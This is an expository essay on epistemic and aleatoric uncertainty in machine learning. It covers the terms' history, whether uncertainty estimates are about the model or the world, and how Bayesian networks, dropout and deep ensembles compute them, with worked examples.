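# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in machine learning, and whether a model's uncertainty is about the model itself

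## Noise, ignorance and what an uncertainty estimate is about

Machine learning researchers commonly divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part they attribute to chance or noise in the thing predicted, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the part they attribute to lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. The words come from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025).

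Writers often describe a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a model's knowledge of its own limits. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), for example, has the subtitle "Enabling Machine Learning Models to Know When They Do Not Know". This description assumes that the estimate is about the model itself, but the usual definitions leave open whether it is about the model or about the part of the world the model makes predictions about.

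### Coins and Swahili

Most of the discussion concerns supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each pairing an input *x* with its correct output *y*, such as a photograph with the names of the objects in it or a patient's record with the diagnosis. The developer also fixes a hypothesis space, the set of input-output rules that the learning method can choose from. For a neural network of a given design, each setting of its weights gives one rule. Training searches for a rule with low average error on the examples, in the hope that it will also do well on new inputs. For a new input, the rule usually returns a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.8 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog", and so on.

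These probabilities already express some uncertainty, but they can be badly off. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It labelled one a typewriter keyboard with 83.14% certainty and the other a stone wall with 87.63%. Even sensible probabilities do not show where the uncertainty comes from. The paper illustrates this by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but they can look up the word (it means head) and cannot look up the result of the next toss.

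A predictive distribution hides the difference between noise and ignorance. Let α be the probability that a certain coin lands heads. Someone who knows that the coin is fair has α = 1/2 and predicts heads with probability 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and spreads belief evenly over every value of α from 0 to 1, also predicts heads with probability ∫α dα = 1/2. After ten heads in a row, however, the first person still predicts heads with probability 1/2, while the second predicts it with probability 11/12. The usual methods for neural networks try to recover this difference by comparing the predictions of many hypotheses, using an entropy formula to quantify how much they differ.

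For a forced, one-off decision, the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may not matter. A panel of the US National Academies points out in *Treatment of Uncertainty* that a rational person should accept the same bet on a coin before the flip as after it, while a hand still covers the result. The difference does matter when a system can decline to answer, wait, or collect more data. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) report a case from active learning, where an algorithm picks examples for people to label next. Picking examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than picking at random, whereas adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

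### Where the two terms come from

The distinction is much older than machine learning. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the modern concept of probability appeared around 1660 and that, from the start, it could mean either a degree of belief or the frequency with which something happens. In *The History of Emergences* (2007), a review of Hacking's book, the historian Lorraine Daston adds that the mathematics fits either meaning and that people still confuse the two. In her example, a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain might mean that the meteorologists are 70 percent certain of rain, that rain fell on 70 percent of similar days in the past, that rain will fall for 70 percent of the period, or that 70 percent of well-informed meteorologists expect it. Past frequency comes closest to the official meaning, though each of the others has had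 defenders.

Engineers who assess risk later applied the two words to uncertainty in their models. A committee on earthquake hazard, whose work the National Academies panel reviewed, asked analysts to strictly separate aleatory uncertainty, which is inherent in a random phenomenon, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge of it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave a more pragmatic rule, under which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model. Researchers still dispute where the line falls and whether it depends on nature or on the modeler. In practice, both kinds can also affect the same quantity. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, mention the wind load on a building. The wind varies by chance,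 but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from limited records, so they also have epistemic uncertainty about those statistics.

The terms reached machine learning in the 2010s, and *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to popularize them. Kendall and Gal built networks that label every pixel of a street scene or estimate its distance, and that map each kind of uncertainty separately. Aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty rose on pixels that were hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to mark, where aleatoric uncertainty did not rise. By 2024 researchers were posting a new preprint on the two uncertainties nearly every day, according to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a critical review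 of the literature published in ICLR Blogposts.

The meaning of epistemic uncertainty narrowed as the term moved from engineering into machine learning. According to Gruber and colleagues, the missing knowledge in the engineering work of the 1990s could be expert judgment, further variables, or the right type of model. Later, networks became so flexible that researchers assumed some setting of the weights must fit the truth, and epistemic uncertainty came to mean mostly not having found that setting yet. This made it easy to think of epistemic uncertainty as something inside the network.

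### Two readings of one definition

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's introduction supports two quite different ideas of what epistemic uncertainty is. They first write that it refers to "the epistemic state of the agent", as opposed to any random phenomenon, and that in machine learning the agent is a learning algorithm. That sounds like a fact about the learner. Some pages later they describe it as a lack of knowledge about "the perfect predictor", and this predictor has an exact definition:

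*f\**(*x*) = argmin<sub>*ŷ*</sub> ∫ ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*) d*P*(*y* | *x*)

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the true distribution of outcomes for an input *x*, and ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*) is the penalty for answering *ŷ* when the outcome is *y*. The perfect predictor *f\** gives, for each input, the answer with the lowest expected penalty. It depends on the penalty, which people choose, and on the true distribution, but not on any training set or network weights. Retraining a diagnostic network from scratch would therefore leave *f\** unchanged, but a change in how the disease produces its symptoms would alter it.

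Kendall and Gal's paper contains the same two ideas. They explain epistemic uncertainty as "our ignorance about which model generated our collected data", which makes it the researchers' ignorance of a process in the world, but they also call it "a property of the model and not of the data". Later papers use one idea or the other, and some use both. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties, defines epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge about the process that generates the data, so anyone who knew the true probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's training data inform the model about a particular prediction. *Epistemic Deep Learning* first describes it as ignorance of the process behind an observed phenomenon, and later calls it epistemic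 "as it concerns the model itself".

Loose wording explains part of this. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists half a dozen papers that don't clearly separate a model's predictions from the process that generates the data, and concludes that the two terms are used for too many concepts. Tidier mathematics would help, but explaining what the estimates are about also requires two further notions.

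### Whose uncertainty, and about what

Every uncertainty has a bearer, who is uncertain, and a content, which includes what the uncertainty is about. The two are easy to confuse. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on probability in physics, holds that all uncertainty is "personal and subjective", whatever its source. Its examples of things a person can be uncertain about include tomorrow's weather and the capital of Liberia. These examples are consistent with the claim, because uncertainty about the capital is a state of the person even though it concerns Liberia, and the person could not resolve it by looking inward. The National Academies panel mentioned both the bearer and the content when it described earthquake probabilities as uncertainty "on the part of the analyst about" the states and laws of nature, such as how many large earthquakes will strike a region in the next 50 years.

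Epistemic uncertainty is a state of the learner, but it doesn't follow that it is about the learner. The estimates may still be about the learner, though that needs a separate argument. People are probably drawn to the inference because reducing epistemic uncertainty changes the learner and not what the uncertainty is about. For example, looking up the word "kichwa" changes what a person knows without changing the word.

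Philosophers of mind determine a state's content more precisely by asking what would make the state correct or incorrect. Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes Fred Dretske's view that the power to misrepresent helps define what a representation is. In a discussion of Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, Egan treats "content" and "correctness condition" as the same thing. On this approach, we find out what an internal state is about by looking for the circumstances in which it would be mistaken.

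Suppose a person looks at two lines of nearly equal length and believes, with 60% confidence, that the left-hand line is longer. Measuring the lines would show whether this belief is correct. If the person also thinks, "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer," that thought is about their own state of mind. It is true if they are uncertain and false if they have already made up their mind, so it can be true even if the right-hand line is longer.

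The belief about the lines is world-directed, or first-order, because it is about things outside the believer. The thought about being uncertain is self-directed, and is a case of metacognition, or cognition about one's own cognition. The figure of 60% measures how strongly the person holds the belief about the lines. It does not make that belief self-directed, since an animal with no notion of itself or of beliefs could hold one just as weakly. Carruthers and Williams (2019) make this point in *Comparative Metacognition* against psychologists who claim that animals monitor their own uncertainty. They argue that first-order estimates of risk explain the animals' behavior better.

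Daston's rain forecast shows the same contrast in a public statement. If "70 percent chance of rain" meant that the meteorologists are 70 percent certain, it would be true whenever they were that certain, and nobody could check it against weather records.

An ordinary class probability from a network, such as 0.6 for "cat", looks like the 60% belief about the lines. It is harder to say what an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is about. Suppose a medical system returns a probability of 0.3 for some disease and attaches a high epistemic uncertainty to it. This might mean that the true frequency of the disease in patients like this one could be far from 0.3, which is a claim about patients. It might instead mean that the system has learned too little about such patients for its answer to be reliable. Both readings are natural, and the quantities they describe will often rise and fall together,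 so we can't tell from the number alone which reading is right.

### Three things called "the model"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "model". People who say that an estimate is about "the model itself" may mean the hypothesis space, the fitted network, or the whole deployed system, and "model uncertainty" means something different in each case.

For Hüllermeier and Waegeman, "model uncertainty" concerns the gap between the perfect predictor *f\** and *h\**, the best rule in the hypothesis space. They call the gap between *h\** and *ĥ*, the rule that training actually finds, "approximation uncertainty". Gruber and colleagues prefer "estimation uncertainty" for this second gap, since statisticians already use "approximation error" for the first. A straight line fitted to curved data shows why the two gaps need separate names. With a million points, the method will settle on one line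 almost exactly, so hardly any estimation uncertainty remains, but the line will still be wrong.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that the hypothesis space's shortfall nearly vanishes for networks flexible enough to express almost any rule. Gruber and colleagues object that this holds only if developers have every relevant feature, measured without error, and in many applications they do not. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, find that current methods tend to miss this component, which they call model bias. It would be odd to count uncertainty about the hypothesis space as a network's view of itself, because the developers chose the space before training began.

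Kendall and Gal use "model uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about the weights of a network. The developers of a trained network can look up its weights, but nobody knows which weights would match the process that produced the data. So even "uncertainty about the parameters" can mean uncertainty about the process the network is supposed to match, rather than about the trained network itself.

"The model" can mean a single network or the larger deployed system that contains it. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, a survey by Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), contains an example that shifts between the two meanings. A network for reading handwritten digits gives its highest probability, only 0.3, to the digit 2, and a reader might conclude that "the model" is unsure. But if the network is one of ten and all ten give 0.3, then according to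 the survey "the model" is very confident that the probability is 0.3. "The model" now means an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. No single network has access to the agreement among the ten, so if the confidence belongs to anything, it belongs to the system that runs them all and compares their outputs. The difference between system and network is even greater for chatbots. As the ICLR review notes, a chatbot can ask the user a follow-up question and so reduce an uncertainty that its network could not reduce given only the conversation so far.

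Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a chapter written for particle physicists, that "the model" in physics usually means the theory of the particles or the simulation of the detector. In machine learning, it usually means the trained network or the class of functions the network belongs to. They attribute the difference to subject matter, because researchers who work with pictures of cats and dogs have little insight into the process that generated the pictures, and so have no theory of that process to call the model.

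A physicist who runs the same experiment for longer expects the statistical uncertainty to shrink and the systematic uncertainty, which comes largely from imperfect simulation, to stay the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman gloss "aleatoric" as statistical and "epistemic" as systematic, then call the epistemic part reducible, which looks backwards to many physicists. Duarte and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction to different ideas of what further data would be. They also advise physicists to treat a trained network as a fixed function, and judge that uncertainty over its weights has little to do with what physicists mean by systematic uncertainty. In physics, then, "model uncertainty" concerns whether the theory and the simulation match the world, while in a machine-learning paper the term suggests the shortcomings of a piece of software.

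### Why it matters

If estimates of epistemic uncertainty are self-directed by nature, then self-monitoring is very easy to achieve. A student can train five small networks on pictures of digits in an afternoon and add a few lines of code to measure how far their answers differ. On the self-directed reading, the resulting program represents its own ignorance, which is a textbook case of metacognition.

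If every epistemic uncertainty is about the system that has it, then even a Geiger counter that calculates an error bar represents its own ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classes the error bar on the rate of a random process, such as radioactive decay, as epistemic, because it reflects imperfect knowledge of the rate and shrinks as counts accumulate. A counter that registers *N* decays in *T* seconds estimates the rate as *N*/*T*, with an error of about √*N*/*T*. A hundred counts in 100 seconds give 1.0 ± 0.1 per second, and ten thousand counts in 10,000 seconds give 1.00 ± 0.01.

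Many people would take the ability to monitor one's own knowledge as a sign of at least minimal self-awareness. The triviality worry is that if five small networks and a subtraction are enough for this ability, then either minimal self-awareness is almost everywhere or self-monitoring is a poor sign of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe confident mistakes like those of EfficientNet in terms of the "limited awareness of neural networks of their own competence". Read literally, this implies that an ensemble remedies a lack of self-awareness, which is more than most people who train ensembles would claim. The worry does not refute the self-directed reading, since a capacity can be both simple and real. But anyone who holds that reading has to accept that self-monitoring can be this simple or find a further condition that the Geiger counter does not meet.

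There are three main views of what an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is about. On the world-directed view, it is about the process that generates the data, or the best predictor of it, and not about the system that has the estimate. On the self-directed view, it is about the model's own ignorance, meaning how well training has prepared the model for the input at hand. On the third view, it is about neither until a system uses it in a way that makes it about one or the other.

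## How Bayesian networks and ensembles produce the numbers

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, which gives one prediction for each input. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles use different methods to produce several predictions for the same input, and a formula then turns the differences among those predictions into a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### From a prior to an averaged prediction

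A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that the developer chooses before training. The usual choice is a bell curve centered on zero for every weight, which favors small weights. The training data then enter through Bayes' rule. With *w* for the weights and *D* for the data,

*p*(*w* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *w*) *p*(*w*) / *p*(*D*)

The left-hand side is the posterior. A weight setting gains probability if it gave high probability to the correct answers in the training data, and loses probability if it did not. The prediction for a new input *x* is an average over all settings, each counted according to its posterior probability:

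*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

MacKay (1992) and Neal (1995) first developed the Bayesian treatment of neural networks, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) recount in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

In a toy example, a diagnostic network has only three possible weight settings, A, B and C, each with a prior probability of 1/3. The training data are two patients who both have the disease. Setting A gives these patients disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, B gives 0.6 and 0.6, and C gives 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying each setting's two probabilities gives likelihoods of 0.72, 0.36 and 0.12. Because the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.2, gives the posterior probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the three settings give a new patient probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the network's prediction is the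 posterior-weighted average, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71.

Ordinary training is a special case of this. A doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), shows that minimizing the usual training error plus a penalty on large weights finds the single setting with the highest posterior probability. In the toy case, ordinary training would keep only A and predict 0.9.

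The prior can matter a good deal. If the developer had started with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, the same two patients would have left A, B and C equally probable, and the averaged prediction would have been 0.53. According to the thesis, how to choose a prior is still an open question, and the usual bell curve is an odd choice because its density is highest where every weight is zero, a setting that usually fits the data very badly.

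The prior has most influence on inputs far from the training data. The thesis illustrates this with a straight line, *y* = *θ*₁*x* + *θ*₂, and a single data point at *x* = 1/3, *y* = 1. Infinitely many lines pass through this point, including *y* = 1 and *y* = 3*x*, which give 1 and 3 at *x* = 1. If both parameters have independent bell-curve priors with variance σ², and the data point contains no noise, the variance of the prediction at *x* is σ²(3*x* − 1)²/10. This is zero at the data point, 0.4σ² at *x* = 1 and 2.5σ² at *x* = 2. Doubling the prior variance doubles these figures, although the data are the same. The data point rules out most combinations of slope and intercept, but along the line of combinations that fit it, the posterior is as wide as the prior.

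### Approximating the posterior

With three settings, the average is a sum of three terms, but for a real network it is an integral over every possible combination of weights. Even a small network in the thesis, with five hidden layers of 20 units, has 1,741 parameters. Trying ten values for each would mean checking 10¹⁷⁴¹ combinations. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes exact or near-exact Bayesian inference as impractical for most real tasks, and nearly everyone who uses a Bayesian network relies on an approximation.

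Variational methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution *q*, typically a separate bell curve for each weight, with its own center and width. Graves (2011) and Blundell and colleagues (2015) made this practical for neural networks. Training adjusts the centers and widths to maximize

E<sub>*q*</sub>[log *p*(*D* | *w*)] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*(*w*))

The first term rewards weight settings that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes *q* for moving away from the prior, which keeps the widths from shrinking to zero. To make a prediction, the program draws several weight settings from *q*, runs the input through the network once with each, and averages the results.

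Giving each weight its own bell curve doubles the number of values to store and leaves out how the weights vary together. Recording how a million weights vary together would take a table with a trillion entries. Even the more scalable variational methods struggle as architectures become more complex, according to *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

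Markov chain Monte Carlo instead moves through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It approximates the posterior more accurately but is very slow. Izmailov and colleagues used a computationally intensive version in 2021 to get a reference posterior, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the faster approximations often differ substantially from it.

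Dropout at test time needs only one trained network and takes the least computation of the widely used approximations. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step so that they do not become too dependent on one another. Normally all the units are on once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed to keep switching units off at random during prediction, so that the same input gives a slightly different answer on each run. They showed that, under certain assumptions, these answers approximate the predictions of a Bayesian model. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study on identifying molecules from their mass spectra, ran each input through one network 50 times, with a dropout rate of 0.3.

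The dropout rate is also the method's weak point, because it affects the size of the reported uncertainty as well as the training. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) objects that a credible approximation to the posterior should depend on the training data, but developers do not tune the dropout rate on those data. The objection seems right about the scale of the estimates, since raising the rate usually increases them without providing any new information about what the network has failed to learn. The estimates can still rank inputs usefully, because some predictions change more than others when units are missing.

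### The same data with different random seeds

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a simpler, non-Bayesian alternative. The developer trains several copies of one network separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. For a new input, the average of the copies' predictions serves as the ensemble's prediction, and their spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

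The differences come from the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The seed fixes the starting weights and usually also the order in which the network sees the examples. The mass-spectrometry researchers trained five copies with seeds 42 to 46. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that some developers also vary training settings at random to make the copies more diverse. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the seed as an extra input to the learning method, so the same data and seed always give the same network.

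Seeds matter because training changes the weights in small steps from wherever they start, and a large network has many weight settings with low error. Fort and colleagues (2020) found that networks with different seeds end up in low-error regions with high-error barriers between them. Variational methods and dropout usually stay near a single solution, so they miss the differences between regions. Gillis and Trappenberg say this is probably why ensembles do better in comparisons.

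The members of a deep ensemble normally all train on the same examples, so the ensemble does not directly test what would happen with different data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* separates the variation between training runs on fixed data from the variation between datasets. Better optimization or averaging over runs reduces the first, and more data reduces the second. Disagreement between members reflects a shortage of data only indirectly, because different starting points can lead to different functions where the examples leave the answer open. But if something in the design or training pushes every member to the same answer there, they will disagree little however few examples there are.

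Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are Bayesian. One can write an ensemble as a crude posterior that gives equal probability to each trained network and none to anything else. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) defended this reading, arguing that a Bayesian would want to average over several regions of good solutions. But the procedure doesn't ensure that training runs land in each region as often as the posterior would require. Pearce and colleagues (2020) moved the method closer to Bayesian inference by pulling each member toward its own random draw from a prior. The thesis concludes that researchers hardly accept plain ensembles as a Bayesian method, though their results are promising.

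In 2026 researchers still treat deep ensembles as the standard to beat. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares them with variational networks and test-time dropout, as three of the most common methods. Researchers mostly judge the methods by three kinds of test:

- **Calibration:** of the answers that a system gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right.
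- **Detecting unfamiliar inputs:** a system trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, for example, should report higher uncertainty when it gets photographs of house numbers.
- **Selective prediction:** a system that declines to answer the most uncertain cases should make fewer errors on the rest.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles high on the first two, and variational networks and dropout medium. These ratings are rough and draw on studies with different datasets and designs. Part of the ensembles' advantage comes from using more compute, since training five networks takes five times as much as training one. The gap narrows when developers calibrate the individual networks properly.

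An ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends more on how much its members differ than on how many there are. BatchEnsemble, a 2020 method that needs less compute than a standard ensemble, gives all members one shared set of weights, with small adjustments for each. Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found that its members compute almost the same function. The members therefore disagree little even on unfamiliar inputs, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate the method low on both tests.

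### Splitting the entropy

Whichever method supplies the predictions, the most common way to compare them uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H[*p*] = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

For a yes-or-no question, the entropy is 0 bits if one answer is certain and 1 bit if both are equally likely. With *M* predictions *p*₁, …, *p*<sub>*M*</sub> for the same input and their average *p̄*, the disagreement term is

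H[*p̄*] − (1/*M*) Σ H[*p*<sub>*m*</sub>]

Researchers call the entropy of the average prediction "total uncertainty", the average entropy of the separate predictions "aleatoric uncertainty", and the difference "epistemic uncertainty". The difference goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design. Houlsby and colleagues used it in 2011, under the name BALD, to choose which examples to label next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces the use of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for this formula to work by Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017. Whether the terms are accurate is a separate question from how to calculate the quantities.

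Two ensembles that estimate whether a patient has a disease can both give an average probability of 0.5, so that the total uncertainty is 1 bit in each case. In the first, every member gives 0.5. Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average entropy is also 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. In the second, half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01. Each prediction has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.92 bits.

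Most cases fall in between. Suppose five members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The members' individual entropies are 0.469, 0.722, 0.881, 0.971 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.753. The disagreement is 0.971 − 0.753 = 0.218 bits, so more than three quarters of the total counts as noise under the formula.

The difference is also called mutual information, because it equals the information the true outcome is expected to provide about which prediction to trust. In the ensemble split between 0.99 and 0.01, each half is equally likely to be right before the outcome is known, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the patient turns out to have the disease, Bayes' rule gives the half that predicted 0.99 a probability of 0.99. That leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the outcome has provided 0.92 bits. When every member gives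 0.5, the outcome is equally likely under all of them, so it provides no information about which to trust.

A similar split, based on variance, applies to predictions of a quantity such as temperature. Each member predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means counts as epistemic uncertainty.

### What would change the number

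In the toy case with settings A, B and C, the disagreement for the new patient is 0.215 bits when we weight the averages by the posterior probabilities. If the training data had included two more patients like the first two, the posterior would have concentrated further on A, and the disagreement would have fallen to 0.130 bits. With the original two patients but the prior of 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, it would have been 0.266 bits, so the disagreement depends on the prior as well as the data.

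A different seed can have a larger effect in a small ensemble. If the member that gave 0.2 in the five-member example had started from other weights and ended up giving 0.7, the disagreement would have dropped from 0.218 to 0.096 bits. Neither the patient, the data nor the network design would have changed. Each method responds differently to such changes:

| | Variational Bayesian network | Test-time dropout | Deep ensemble |
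|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the predictions** | Weight settings drawn from *q* | One trained network with random units off | Several separately trained networks |
| **More data** | Usually narrows *q* in the directions that the data constrain | Changes the trained weights, but not a fixed dropout rate | Usually brings members together on similar inputs |
| **Another seed** | Can lead to another solution and gives different draws | Gives another trained network and other random units | Replaces the members |
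| **Another architecture** | Changes which functions the prior and *q* cover | Changes which units dropout can remove | Changes which functions the members can learn |
| **Another prior** | Changes the training objective directly | No separately stated prior; dropout rate and weight penalty have a similar role | No stated prior in the plain version; starting weights and any weight penalty have a similar role |
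| **Place of the calculation** | A routine that compares the runs | A routine that compares the runs | A routine that compares the members' outputs |

In the ideal Bayesian case, the posterior settles on a single function as the data grow without limit, and the disagreement vanishes. Real methods only approximate this, and with finite data their uncertainty estimates all depend on both the training examples and the developer's choices.

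### Many weights, one function

A wide spread over weights need not mean a wide spread over predictions, because many weight settings give exactly the same function. Describing epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty about the weights" can misleadingly imply that the two go together.

If a hidden unit multiplies a positive input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, the output is six times the input. Weights of 1 and 6, or 6 and 1, would give the same output. For the common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, the three versions match on every input. Three draws from a posterior could therefore have very different weights but identical predictions.

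Reordering hidden units creates even more duplicates. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 20 units has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, orders, so the network with five such layers has around 10⁹² equivalent versions of a typical weight setting. These versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the prior doesn't depend on the order of units within a layer, the true posterior would remain spread over all these versions even after the network's function had become certain.

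*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* warns against using the entropy of the weights to measure how much predictive uncertainty could fall with more data, because different weights can give the same predictions. The disagreement term avoids this problem because it compares only the predictions for a particular input. Small differences in weights can also produce large differences in predictions. For example, two lines with the same intercept whose slopes differ by 0.1 are 100 apart at *x* = 1,000.

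Two settings can agree on the training data without being exact duplicates. The lines *y* = 1 and *y* = 3*x* both fit the point at *x* = 1/3, but they predict different values at *x* = 1, so a second data point there could distinguish between them. A measure of epistemic uncertainty is supposed to detect this kind of disagreement.

### Where the calculation happens

As with the ten digit-reading networks, no member of a deep ensemble detects the disagreement. The members could run on different computers in different weeks. A separate routine, whose deletion would not change any of the networks, averages their outputs and subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of that average.

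Test-time dropout uses a single network, but each run retains nothing from earlier runs, so the comparison again takes place outside the network. A variational network does store information about uncertainty in the width of each weight's bell curve. However, these widths are the same for every input, while the disagreement between runs varies from patient to patient and can be found only when a routine compares several runs on the same record.

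A developer could instead train a network to output its uncertainty along with its answer. The thesis compares the two approaches on a network that turns points on a plane into small images of handwritten digits. One version also learned to output a variance for each pixel. This worked well near the training data, where the variance was high at the edges of the digits, but the variance was lowest in a region far from any training data. The other version had a distribution over its weights, and a routine calculated the variance from the different images those weights produced. That variance behaved sensibly away from the data too. The thesis calls the first variance "predicted" and the second "deduced", and attributes the failure to the way a predicted variance depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Evidential networks, which output a distribution over probability distributions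 in a single run, also predict their uncertainty in this sense.

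## The view that the estimates are about the world

On the world-directed view, the posterior of a Bayesian neural network distributes belief over competing hypotheses about how the data arise. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) treats a trained network as an estimate of a true function, such as the relation between patients' records and their diseases, and notes that another network might have estimated that function equally well.

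The main argument for the view is that observing the world would resolve the uncertainty, while inspecting the model would not. In the toy diagnostic example, weight settings A, B and C gave a new patient disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. A developer could inspect every weight in all three and still not know which probability is closest to the truth. A hospital could find out by following 100 patients with similar records. If about 90 of them turned out to have the disease, A's estimate would be about right for such patients and C's would be far too low. The uncertainty therefore seems to be about patients.

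### Weights as hypotheses

One objection is that network weights are not natural hypotheses about anything. "Weight number 4,017 equals 0.3" is not a claim about the world in the way that "smoking raises the risk of this disease" is. *A Priori Uncertainty Quantification of Reacting Turbulence Closure Models* (2024), a study of networks that model turbulent reacting flows, raises a practical version of the problem. Each weight interacts with many others, so its effect on the output is hard to gauge, and researchers cannot meaningfully decide in advance which values are plausible.

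Defenders of the view reply that the hypotheses are the functions the weights compute. Setting A as a whole assigns a probability of disease to every possible patient record, which is a claim about patients that can be right or wrong even though no single weight can. The reply also accounts for the many weight settings that compute the same function, by counting them as one hypothesis. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) concentrates on functions that agree on every training example but may differ elsewhere, which are the hypotheses the data do not yet distinguish.

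*Connecting the Dots* (2024) grants that people arguably care more about the function a network learns than about individual weights in a million-dimensional space. It also warns that stating prior beliefs about a complicated function is not necessarily easier than stating them about weights. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a well-founded prior, but a belief does not have to be well founded to be about patients.

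### Parameters as data not yet seen

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a more radical answer that does without hypotheses about parameters. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that for de Finetti probabilities belong to observable events, and parameters are only an intermediate tool for predicting future events from past ones. According to Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, he considered parameters "metaphysical". *Quantitative comparisons between finitary posterior distributions and Bayesian posterior distributions* (2008) attributes to him the related demand that an experiment should be able, at least in theory, to show whether a hypothesis about a parameter is true.

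De Finetti started from exchangeability. A person's probabilities for a sequence are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference, so that heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. De Finetti proved that anyone whose probabilities for an endless series of tosses are exchangeable must predict as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance α of landing heads:

*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*<sub>*n*</sub>) = ∫ ∏ *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | α) d*π*(α)

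*π* acts as a prior over α, which is the share of heads in the infinite series. The person never had to form a belief about α separately from their beliefs about tosses.

Fortini and Petrone warn against reading the formula literally, using the example of a person who draws balls from an urn. The urn contains white balls and balls of one other color in unknown proportions. Its contents were fixed from the beginning, so nobody first picked them at random from the prior, as a literal reading would suggest. The prior expresses the information of the person drawing. The uncertainty is therefore that person's, but it is still about the balls.

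In the earlier coin example, the person who began with no knowledge of the coin predicts another head with probability 11/12 after ten heads in a row. If this person then learned the results of all future tosses, they could work out the share of heads and would have no uncertainty left about α.

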